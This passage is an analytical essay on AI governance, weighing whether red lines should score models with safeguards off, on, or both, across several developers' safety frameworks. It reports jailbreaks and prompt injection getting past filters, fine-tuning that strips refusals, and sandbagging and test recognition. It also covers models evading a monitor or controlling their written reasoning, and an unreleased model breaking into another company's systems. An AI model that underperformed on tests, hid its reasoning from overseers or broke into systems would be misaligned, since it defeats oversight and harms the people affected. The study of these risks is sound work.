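A score with safeguards off is also a lower bound, because the test may miss some of what the model can do, but it is normally higher than the score with safeguards on. Someone who can train the model further may also add abilities that it lacked. The premise that a red line has to cover every possible attack is more disputable. If a rule only had to keep the risk tolerably low, good evidence about the attacks people are likely to try might be enough.

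### Weights and filters

A model's abilities last as long as somebody keeps the weights, but its safeguards work only while the developer maintains them, applies them to a given user and keeps attackers from getting around them. On this argument, a limit meant to be permanent should depend on what the model can do without safeguards.

Developers change safeguards quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers to stop people from using it to build rival frontier models. On 11 June, two days after the launch, it updated the system card because it had changed the safeguards to send requests that triggered them to an Opus model instead. These safeguards had nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks, but the change shows how soon a description of a safeguarded system can go out of date.

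Safeguards can also become tighter. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms. Anthropic's system card reports that this general-release model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Narrowing the margin later, as Anthropic plans, would not reduce the model's cyber ability.

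Developers sometimes provide the means to remove their own safeguards. Bowen and colleagues pointed out in early 2025 that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on their own data, with no restrictions on what the data contained. They considered it trivial to remove the safeguards this way.

Although weights last longer than filters, a score with safeguards off can still change, because the same weights can do more when somebody finds better prompts or tools. The change is nearly always towards greater ability, which strengthens the case for watching the model.

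### What an inspector can check

An international agreement needs test results that outsiders can repeat. Inspectors can take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, record the test questions and tools, and run the same test on the same model a year later. Tests of a commercial service are much harder to repeat because its behaviour depends on the current classifiers, the fallback model and the user's account, any of which may change from week to week.

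Much of this change is deliberate. In its 2024 plans for safeguards, Anthropic said it would regularly update its classifiers with material from monitoring, red teaming and its bounty programme, and retrain them quickly after a new jailbreak. It also wanted to be able to adjust the model's prompting when it could not patch a jailbreak immediately. A developer that froze its filters to help inspectors would make its product less safe.

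The argument from verification is weaker when it comes to access, because anyone with an account can test the public product, but outsiders can test the unmitigated model only if the developer cooperates or a law compels it to. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) had no access to unmitigated models for their case study, so they estimated dangerous chemical knowledge from questions harmless enough to pass the filters. They urged companies to let government institutes test the unmitigated versions under strict security.

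Access has improved since then. Anthropic now gives some outside evaluators versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, found that the company's published risk reports still depend largely on self-reporting.

If a developer creates a helpful-only model by using extra training to remove refusals, inspectors test different weights from the ones the developer sells. Inspectors would need to confirm that one version came from the other and that the extra training had not damaged the model's skills. A regulator could reduce this problem by making the helpful-only version itself or by specifying how the developer must make it.

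### Acting before the harm

A halt cannot undo an epidemic or recover stolen money, so it has to come before the harm. Developers can test a model during training, long before it has a full set of filters. Testing it without safeguards therefore gives the earliest useful warning, whereas a red line scored with safeguards on is not crossed until somebody gets past them.

Companies already collect this earlier evidence. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model and factors the trend during training into its final judgement. Its August 2026 risk report covers both released and unreleased models.

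An early warning also has to leave time to act on it. Anthropic's first scaling policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning while there was still some room to scale a model up safely. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Testing without safeguards gives an earlier warning than waiting for a jailbreak, but that warning may still come too late.

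### Locked models, medicine and credit for safeguards

Suppose a developer discovers through responsible testing that its new model can design weapons, and moves the weights to a vault with no network connection. Nobody has used the model outside those tests. The model still crosses the red line if it is scored without safeguards. Governments accept some comparable arrangements. Two guarded laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, legally hold live smallpox virus.

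Supporters can reply that the Beijing statement covers systems that companies have developed as well as those they have deployed, and that access controls depend on the people who run them. A halt trigger would stop the company from building something more capable until everybody understood what it already had, and need not treat the company as a wrongdoer. This reply seems good for a model on a company's ordinary servers, where Anthropic thinks a determined state could have a significant chance of stealing the weights. It is less convincing for a truly isolated copy. An agreement could let a developer comply by deleting the weights, which would at least give it a way to end the halt.

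The loss to defence and medicine is a harder objection to answer, because the same abilities serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its models had helped defenders secure critical software and were speeding up the development of new treatments. By November, it had expanded the programmes through which organisations in both fields can apply to use Mythos.

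Even the evidence of danger comes partly from beneficial work. In the exercise that gave Anthropic its strongest sign that a model could help with novel weapons, teams worked on protecting rice from a disease. Another important result came from a task about adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses that doctors use to carry gene therapy into the body. The model had to predict which of 1,000 modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 had the best median score under all five test conditions, and its performance stayed steady when it received potentially misleading training data that disrupted other models' performance. A model that was better at gene-therapy research would score higher on this test, and so come closer to triggering a halt.

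A halt trigger could leave existing models with hospitals and security teams, but society would lose whatever the next model might have done. Supporters have to argue that this loss is smaller than the risk, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill millions but much less so for a cyberattack whose damage barely counts as "serious financial losses". The objection is stronger for cyberattacks because the Beijing red line on them is vague.

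Developers could also complain that they get no credit for better safeguards, since a company that spends heavily on classifiers would face the same halt as one that spends nothing. Anthropic's policy avoids this by giving credit for safeguards after a model crosses a threshold, but a red line requires the developer to stop.

Scoring without safeguards does reward one kind of precaution, which is keeping dangerous abilities out of the weights, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data. If this works, the score falls, and the protection remains wherever the weights are used. It probably works better for specialised virology than for hacking, which draws on the general programming skill that customers pay for.

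### When tests without safeguards understate ability

Testing a model with its safeguards off can still underestimate what it can do. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, and began to track such gaps.

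The wording of a prompt can make a large difference to a model's measured ability. One test from the June Anthropic card measures whether a model can control its written reasoning, for example by leaving out a forbidden word. This matters because developers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute warned Anthropic that the standard prompt might understate the ability, and supplied another. With the new prompt, Mythos 5 improved more than any other model tested. Fine-tuning can draw out less of an ability than prompting does. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on examples of successful sabotage, the model improved less at evading a monitor than it did with an optimised prompt, and declined the sabotage more often.

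More time and good examples also help a model perform better. In the RNA design test from Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos 5 normally had two hours of tool use. When Anthropic instead gave it 24 hours, twice as much text to work with and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, its results improved on every measure except overall prediction. A patient attacker could provide the same kind of help.

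Some of the weaknesses that experts saw in Mythos 5 may be temporary, even if nobody changes the weights. Anthropic expects that better prompts and supporting software could probably reduce two of them: inventing citations and data, and losing track of constraints in long sessions. Weaknesses like these are poor evidence that a model is safely below a red line.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic worries that a model could recognise a test and do badly to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring. It found no concerning cases in the final Mythos 5, although the helpful-only version sometimes hesitated over harmful biology tasks. In one transcript, that version noticed that the task looked like an automated evaluation and gave this as part of its reason for helping, so recognising the test seems to have made it more cooperative.

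Anthropic discounted the hesitation partly because some of its most important tests, such as the rice exercise, involve nothing harmful. That is a fair answer if the model is reluctant to do harm, but a model trying to avoid restrictions would have a reason to underperform on harmless tests too. Anthropic's August risk report lists, among the limits of its analysis of misaligned AI, the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes and the possibility that they recognise tests more often than it believes.

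Scoring the product with its safeguards on would make testing even harder, because testers would have to find the best jailbreak as well as the best prompt. The usual remedy for capabilities that tests miss is a safety margin, with the halt trigger set below the dangerous level. But a wider margin stops more models that would have been harmless, which does more harm to medicine and defence. Two competent teams could also still get different scores from the same weights. For inspectors to produce comparable results, an agreement will have to specify how much time, computing power and prompt searching each test must include.

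## The case for scoring the system that users reach

People who would score the safeguarded system argue that a red line exists to prevent harm, and that the harm depends on what people can get a system to do. Suppose two companies sell products built on the same weights, one with filters that work and the other with none. A criminal can get only the second product to write an attack, but a test with safeguards off gives both the same score. Anthropic defended Fable 5 on similar grounds in June 2026, when the US government issued an order against it.

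### The Seoul commitments

Many leading developers accepted a version of this view in May 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. Sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had also signed the Beijing statement. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks that, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

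The words "unless adequately mitigated" put safeguards into the score. Let R(m, s) be the risk from model m with safeguards s, and T the level at which risk becomes intolerable. Scored without safeguards, the model crosses the line when:

R(m, no safeguards) ≥ T

Under the Seoul commitments, the company can carry on with the same model as long as it applies safeguards for which:

R(m, s) < T

It has to stop only if no safeguards it could apply would bring the risk that low. The UK government expected this to happen only in "the most extreme circumstances".

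The actual text is less strict than the formula. A closing note lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, implemented safeguards or other factors, so a company could use a test without safeguards as its first warning. But the decision to continue depends on the risk left after safeguards, which the company assesses itself. The signatories also promised to align their thresholds with international agreements joined by their home governments. A treaty that required models to be scored without safeguards could therefore change what the commitments require.

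### Narayanan and Kapoor on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Take phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to follow the link, as thousands of ordinary work emails do. The criminal can ask the model for the email without mentioning the malicious page, so the model has nothing to detect and could refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails.

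Attackers can split other tasks into innocent parts in the same way. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist can ask a model to summarise true news stories, then add the misleading framing themselves. None of these requests requires a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, at the point where attackers use its output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses to stop phishing. They make a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

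If harm depends on a model's surroundings, a score for the weights alone cannot measure it. But the same reasoning undermines the most common way of scoring a product, which is to count its refusals. An attacker who asks only innocent-looking questions can get answers from a product with a perfect refusal rate. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can always misuse a model, so they want red teams to build the most powerful attacks they can rather than test whether misuse is possible. Those attacks would give defenders an early warning, and building them is closer to a test with safeguards off.

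Their argument also has less force when a model lacks a dangerous ability. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. No user can get a working exploit from a model that can't write one, but once a model can, the harm depends on who asks and what they do next. The Beijing cyberattack line is about the ability, so the fact that harm depends on context doesn't establish that the line should be scored on the product.

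In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor still favoured defences outside the model. They called nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands) "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. They preferred resilience, with defences spread across society, and warned that governments that don't invest in it may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. They would probably count a halt trigger among those measures, whether it was scored with safeguards on or off.

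### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also want any assessment to include a comparison. Marginal risk is the extra risk from releasing a model, compared with the models and other tools that people already have:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Unlike uplift, both terms account for existing defences. A model could help scammers write emails much faster and still add little risk if spam filters caught the emails.

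Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but substantial risk by generating intimate images of people without their consent. The finding on software flaws predates Mythos 5, so it is a poor guide to current models.

By this measure, a product that passes every dangerous request to an older public model adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. Anthropic made roughly this claim about Fable 5 and cyberattacks. But the baseline can change: once one careless company releases a dangerous model, equally dangerous models from other companies have a low marginal risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which they thought could weaken standards across the industry.

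Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a steadier baseline, which a rival's reckless release doesn't change. It counts an event as a catastrophic outcome only if the event is "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about with existing tools without general-purpose AI.

### How xAI and Meta decide

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used to have an unusually simple test. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August of that year, a system was fit to deploy if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept this criterion in December. Neither version had a number for cyberattacks. Outside testers had found Grok less able than a human professional to chain exploits together, so xAI relied on the model's basic habit of refusing criminal requests.

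The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and omits the 1-in-20 figure. xAI now proceeds if it judges the residual risk acceptable, given the likelihood and size of the harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also acknowledges that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help with developing exploits and running campaigns. The new test is closer to the purpose of a red line than a refusal rate was, but much harder for an outsider to check. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that in August the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the framework gives no figures for those thresholds.

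Meta begins with the outcomes it wants to prevent. In one of its scenarios, an AI system helps someone break into an organisation with typical security and cause mass casualties or significant financial loss, at much lower cost than without frontier AI. Meta first assesses whether the model without safeguards could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and assigns a risk level on that basis. It releases a high-risk model only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which a model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios.

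Like Anthropic, Meta scores models both before and after safeguards, which is fairly normal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes company frameworks as typically using two types of threshold in sequence, starting with capabilities, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assesses risk separately before and after safeguards. xAI and Meta both consider what the model can do, but both allow a model with dangerous capabilities to pass if its safeguards are good enough.

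Meta has also softened its wording on what happens when safeguards aren't good enough. It previously wrote that it would "stop development" of a model if it could not mitigate a critical risk. It now allows development to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which could amount to the same thing but leaves more to Meta's judgement.

### The incentive to build safeguards

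A rule that gives no credit for safeguards removes one reason to build them. Suppose a classifier costs a developer C, and permission to keep selling its model is worth V. If the rule counts safeguards, the classifier pays for itself whenever it raises the chance of getting permission by more than C/V, but it doesn't change that chance if the rule counts only what the weights can do. Meta's rule creates this incentive, since a high-risk model brings in no revenue from customers until its safeguards pass.

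This is a good argument against a rule that would take a product off the market because of the model's ability alone. It is weaker against a halt trigger that only stops the training of more capable models, because a government could separately require safeguards on whatever is already on sale. The developer would then still need those safeguards to keep its revenue. Developers also have other reasons to safeguard their products, including legal ones. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework.

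Giving developers credit for safeguards also rewards them for passing the test, which may be easier than stopping attackers. A developer judged on a fixed set of forbidden questions can train its filter on similar questions.

### A score for particular attacks

xAI's published results show how much depends on the questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests. When testers added a prompt injection, text designed to override the system's instructions, it missed 20%. If the model had answered everything that got past the filter, the product would have passed the 1-in-20 test on the first set and failed it badly on the second. xAI had never specified whether its criterion applied with or without jailbreaks, as the AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) pointed out.

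The kind of task matters too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with at most 2% of harmful requests in chat, even when testers used jailbreaks, but with 30% on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of requests on xAI's standard collection of jailbreaks, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but did worse on the StrongREJECT test, with 3.9% instead of 1.5%, so a regulator comparing the two models would rank them differently depending on the test.

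Averages can also hide the most important failure, a universal jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests. The AI Lab Watch post objects that somebody who finds one can reuse it, however well the system resists everything else. Suppose two systems each give restricted answers to 5% of test questions, and an attacker needs ten such answers. If the first system leaks at random, the attacker will need about 200 requests, nearly all of them refused, and even basic monitoring should detect the attempt. If the second system's leaks all came from test questions with a phrasing that always works, ten requests using that phrasing would be enough.

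### Who holds the evidence

The developer builds the safeguards, chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, although it claimed to have tested the model internally. xAI published a model card in August. About a week later, according to AI Lab Watch, the model still answered a plain request for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, even though the card described filters against this.

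xAI also quietly cut the card within two days. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester and reported its finding that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, as other leading models could. xAI removed the finding and the institute's name but kept the claim that outside testing had found the model's hacking skills below professional level. Anyone who read only the later version would have missed the most important result.

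xAI may be an unusually bad example, but an agreement has to cover companies like it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety work as a whole, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh with a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed. Stelling and colleagues found that 7 of their 12 companies' frameworks made no commitment to internal audit. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer has little interest in building the strongest possible attack on its own model, because it might then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something dangerous. They want independent groups to lead the red teaming.

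The public product is also only one of several versions in use. xAI's December framework let some vetted customers get answers that the public could not. The Grok 4.6 card mentions extra filters on "some deployment surfaces", so safeguards may differ even among ordinary users. Staff may have access to a version with even fewer safeguards. Defenders of scoring the system that users reach can answer that each version should get its own score, based on who can reach it.

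### Testing, monitoring and renewed approval

Defenders can answer the other objections by proposing that an agreement require outside teams to attack the product with methods they choose, and to continue after launch. Testing would then not depend on a fixed set of questions, and the developer would have less control over the evidence. These attacks cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, but regulators in other industries approve products without that kind of proof.

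Monitoring is meant to catch what testers miss. Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it watches live traffic because "no evaluation is exhaustive". Narayanan and Kapoor think finding misuse afterwards is much easier than building a model that recognises it. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and may have an attack to work back from. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. But in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor knew of little reliable evidence on how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. Monitoring also helps less with weapons than with fraud, because a company can close a scammer's account after the first few victims, but somebody who has obtained a workable weapon design no longer needs the account.

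A score can go out of date, and renewed approval would address that. xAI's current framework calls for a full assessment at least once a year, and lists events that may prompt smaller ones, such as an updated model or a serious incident. Meta promises to update its report when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, for example if it releases the weights of a model it had kept closed.

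These intervals look long compared with how often Anthropic has changed Fable 5's safeguards. If every change needed approval, developers could not patch a new jailbreak quickly. A workable rule might let them tighten safeguards immediately but require a new test before they loosened any. Applying that rule would still take some judgement, because retraining a classifier can make it stricter on some requests and more lenient on others.

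With all three measures in place, the red line would work like a licence that a regulator can withdraw when the safeguards stop working. The company would then have to shut down the service. That would protect the public from anyone who needed the service to cause harm, but not from anyone who already had a copy of the weights.

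## The case for recording both scores

Some researchers would keep both scores and use them for different decisions. The score with safeguards off indicates how much harm is possible if the filters fail or somebody steals the weights, so it should determine how well a developer guards the weights and whether it may publish them. The decision to sell the product should depend on the score with safeguards on, which indicates what customers can get. On this view, a developer that gets a dangerous result with safeguards off should take precautions, and should halt only if they fail.

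### Four combinations

Bowen and colleagues set out this position in March 2025. They define harmful capabilities as a model's capacity to increase a user's ability to cause harm, and focus on large-scale harms such as chemical weapons and cybercrime. Their "pre-mitigation" model has no safeguards and should be at least as capable as the released version on uncontroversial tasks. Their "post-mitigation" model has refusal training, filters or both.

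The two scores can combine in four ways. The last column of the table shows which combination each of four models from 2024 had, using a cut-off for dangerous knowledge that Bowen and colleagues chose as an illustration.

| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What the combination permits | Models at a 60% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Sale as a service, and probably release of the weights | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
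| No dangerous ability | Often complies | Possibly release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model | None |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Possibly sale as a restricted service, with secured weights | o1 |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve | GPT-4o |

The dispute over red lines is about models in the third row, which cross the line when scored without safeguards but not when scored with them. Bowen and colleagues would let the developer sell access to such a model but not give outsiders the weights. They would also want highly reliable safeguards before customers could fine-tune it.

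In the case shown in the second row, a developer that tested only with safeguards off would see its model pass, and nobody would discover that the refusals did not work until a later model had dangerous capabilities.

Bowen and colleagues used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions as a proxy for dangerous ability. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70–75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests a poisoner might make, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and the other three models with 10–15%.

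With a cut-off of 80% instead of 60%, none of the four models would count as dangerous. GPT-4o would move to the second row, where it could go on sale but would still need better refusals, and o1 would join Claude and Gemini in the first. The choice of cut-off therefore matters as much as the measurements. The measurements are also rough, because 10–15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers, and multiple-choice questions test knowledge of chemistry more than the ability to design a weapon. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration rather than a final judgment of the models.

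The requests were also plain questions, so a low compliance rate does not show that o1 would have resisted a determined attacker. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to report, as a third result, how easily people can get around the safeguards. A regulator that recorded only ability and refusals of plain requests could put a model in the third row when it belonged in the fourth.

A second experiment showed that ability and refusal can change separately. The researchers fine-tuned several of Meta's Llama models on 55 harmful requests paired with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 70B's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 85% to 6%, but it still got 64% of the chemistry questions right.

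### What developers reported in early 2025

Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry and found that only OpenAI's report on o1 compared the versions with and without safeguards in detail. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with its refusals in place. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't define the term or report how the safeguarded versions did. Meta disclosed a single sentence about weapons tests on Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests. Outside testers mostly had access only to the safeguarded versions.

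Much of this is now out of date, as Anthropic's cyber tests of Fable 5 and the current Google and Meta frameworks show. But the pairs of scores are still incomplete, particularly for weapons.

### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), used the two scores for different purposes. OpenAI planned to rate models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons, and to run the same tests on versions with and without safeguards. If a model scored high or critical without safeguards, OpenAI had to strengthen security against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below with safeguards.

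In cybersecurity, a model rated high could find and exploit flaws in well-defended targets without human help. A model rated medium could make a skilled attacker more productive, for example by halving the time key tasks take. OpenAI could therefore sell a model that could write such exploits, but only if the safeguards limited attackers to a gain in productivity.

The framework could also require OpenAI to halt training. In one of its examples, OpenAI forecasts that a model in training will reach "critical" cyber ability within six months. OpenAI must then stop training until it has safeguards that will keep the model's second score at "high" or below. Because restrictions on access to the weights counted as safeguards, a developer would have got some credit for keeping a dangerous model secure.

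OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this system in April of that year. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings and stopped rating the safeguarded system on the same scale as the model. It now produces two reports. The Capabilities Report covers whether a version of the model that almost never refuses requests has reached either remaining threshold, High or Critical. The Safeguards Report lists the ways in which harm could occur, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk. A group of senior staff reviews both and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

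OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it needs them during development too. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI also had to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is close to a halt trigger scored with safeguards off, except that the company can end the halt by specifying those safeguards and controls itself.

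The new structure makes the purpose of each piece of evidence clearer, but its second score is harder to check. An outsider with access could have run the 2023 tests on the safeguarded system to see whether it scored medium. There is no comparable test for whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch considered the rewrite an improvement overall, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance and so committed OpenAI to little.

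### The halt rule in practice

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown in development that the framework required, but the word in the framework was "halt".

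OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

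Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold and whether OpenAI regarded its new requirements as the missing Critical standard. If "cannot rule out" doesn't count, the duty to halt began only when OpenAI made its firmer finding. *Path to Astra* describes what the safeguards had to prevent and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the previous model. It gives no figure below which OpenAI would have held the model back. The system also uses classifiers and monitoring, so the remaining 8.5% is not its overall failure rate, but an outsider can't tell from these numbers how close the decision was.

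Still, the two scores led to different actions. The result without safeguards led to tighter security and delays during development, while the release decision rested on the judgement about safeguards. A company that tested only its finished product would have had no reason to slow down in August.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching levels that had been hypothetical when the company wrote most of it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided safeguards by where a model runs: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for staff use, and protection against misuse for outside access. Under this approach, a model would need a separate safeguards-on score for each setting.

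### Google's four steps

Google calls the score without safeguards inherent risk and the score with them residual risk. Under version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind first tests a model against Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold below each level to give itself time to respond before the next full assessment. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for less severe but significant risks, including some from weapons.

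If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google treats its risk as acceptable and may continue. If it reaches one, Google applies safeguards and protects the weights, then assesses how well both work. For a Critical level, the assessment draws on a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) described these "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of a fuller account of its process.

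For weapons and cyberattacks, Google requires an acceptable residual risk from misuse only before it deploys a model externally. Before then, staff may use the model and Google may develop it further even if the filters would fail, provided the weights are adequately secured. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, but accepts a lower one if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It can also publish the weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

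The 2023 OpenAI framework was stricter on this point, because a bad enough score with safeguards on also stopped further development. Google's rule makes some sense if the only danger is misuse by customers, since customers cannot misuse a model they don't have. The rule is less reassuring after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

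### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply. Bowen and colleagues quoted the code's second draft, which required a report on each model to compare its risk "with and without safety and security mitigations". They warned that later drafts might drop this requirement.

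The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the comparison. Developers of the most capable models must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. Developers may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document from a research organisation that tests AI models, draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and also treats risk acceptance as a separate step.

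The Code requires both scores but bases the decision to proceed on the risk that remains after safeguards. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and submit them to the EU's AI Office. This brings more outside scrutiny than a voluntary framework does, though the company still makes the first judgement.

### A staged halt trigger

An international agreement could turn the two scores into a halt trigger with stages. Developers would first test a helpful-only version at fixed points during training. If they could not show that it was below the red line, they would have to secure the weights, give up any plan to publish them and notify a regulator, but could continue training. Outside teams would then attack both the safeguards and the security around the weights. A failure of either would require a halt:

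halt = dangerous ability **and** (failed safeguards **or** failed security)

The rule avoids some problems of a single score. A developer with a dangerous model would not have to stop as long as the model stayed securely locked away. Developers would get credit for good safeguards, and their first duties would begin before there was a product to test. A stolen model would count as a failure even if the public service still blocked every dangerous request.

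The agreement would have to define failure carefully. Almost any system gives a forbidden answer occasionally, so a rule that treated every jailbreak as a failure would keep most of the industry halted. A more workable rule would count only a universal jailbreak that the developer could not fix within a set time.

In an invented example, a company is training a model called Heron under an agreement with three standards. The ability threshold is two successes in ten unaided attacks on a defended test network. The safeguards pass if outside experts cannot find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours, and security passes if another team cannot copy the weights in a month.

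Halfway through training, a helpful-only version of Heron succeeds in four of ten attacks. The company moves the weights to better-guarded servers and cancels its plan to publish them. The second team fails to copy them, and training continues. When Heron is finished, the outside experts find a universal jailbreak after 90 hours, so the company is not allowed to release Heron or train anything more capable. It retrains its classifiers, the experts spend their next 500 hours without finding another universal jailbreak, and Heron goes on sale.

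Four months later, a customer publishes a new universal jailbreak. The company closes it in two days, and the agreement allows three, so there is no halt. Then a contractor copies the weights. Neither better filters nor taking Heron off sale would stop the thief from using the stolen copy. This time there is a halt, to keep the company from building a more capable model that the same thief could take. It lasts until the company's security passes a new test.

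If Heron had been scored only without safeguards, it would have triggered a halt halfway through training, and better filters could not have ended the halt. If it had been scored only with safeguards, the first jailbreak would have triggered a halt, but the company would have had no earlier duty to protect the weights, and their theft would not have changed the score.

### One line, two scores

Critics can object that a red line needs a yes-or-no answer. The Beijing statement says no system should cross the line, and a government deciding whether a company is in breach cannot answer with two scores. The staged trigger does give a single answer on whether to halt. But when a model is dangerous without safeguards and behaves safely with them, that answer is to continue, which is also what supporters of scoring the safeguarded system want.

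Recording both scores is less of a compromise than it sounds, because it uses the stricter score, with safeguards off, for security and the release of weights, and the more lenient score, with safeguards on, for halting. Someone who thinks that nobody should build a model able to design weapons, however well guarded, has no reason to accept it. Under the staged trigger, a company could keep training more capable models for years as long as each one passed. An agreement could meet part of this objection by adding a second red line, at a higher level of ability, that is scored with safeguards off.

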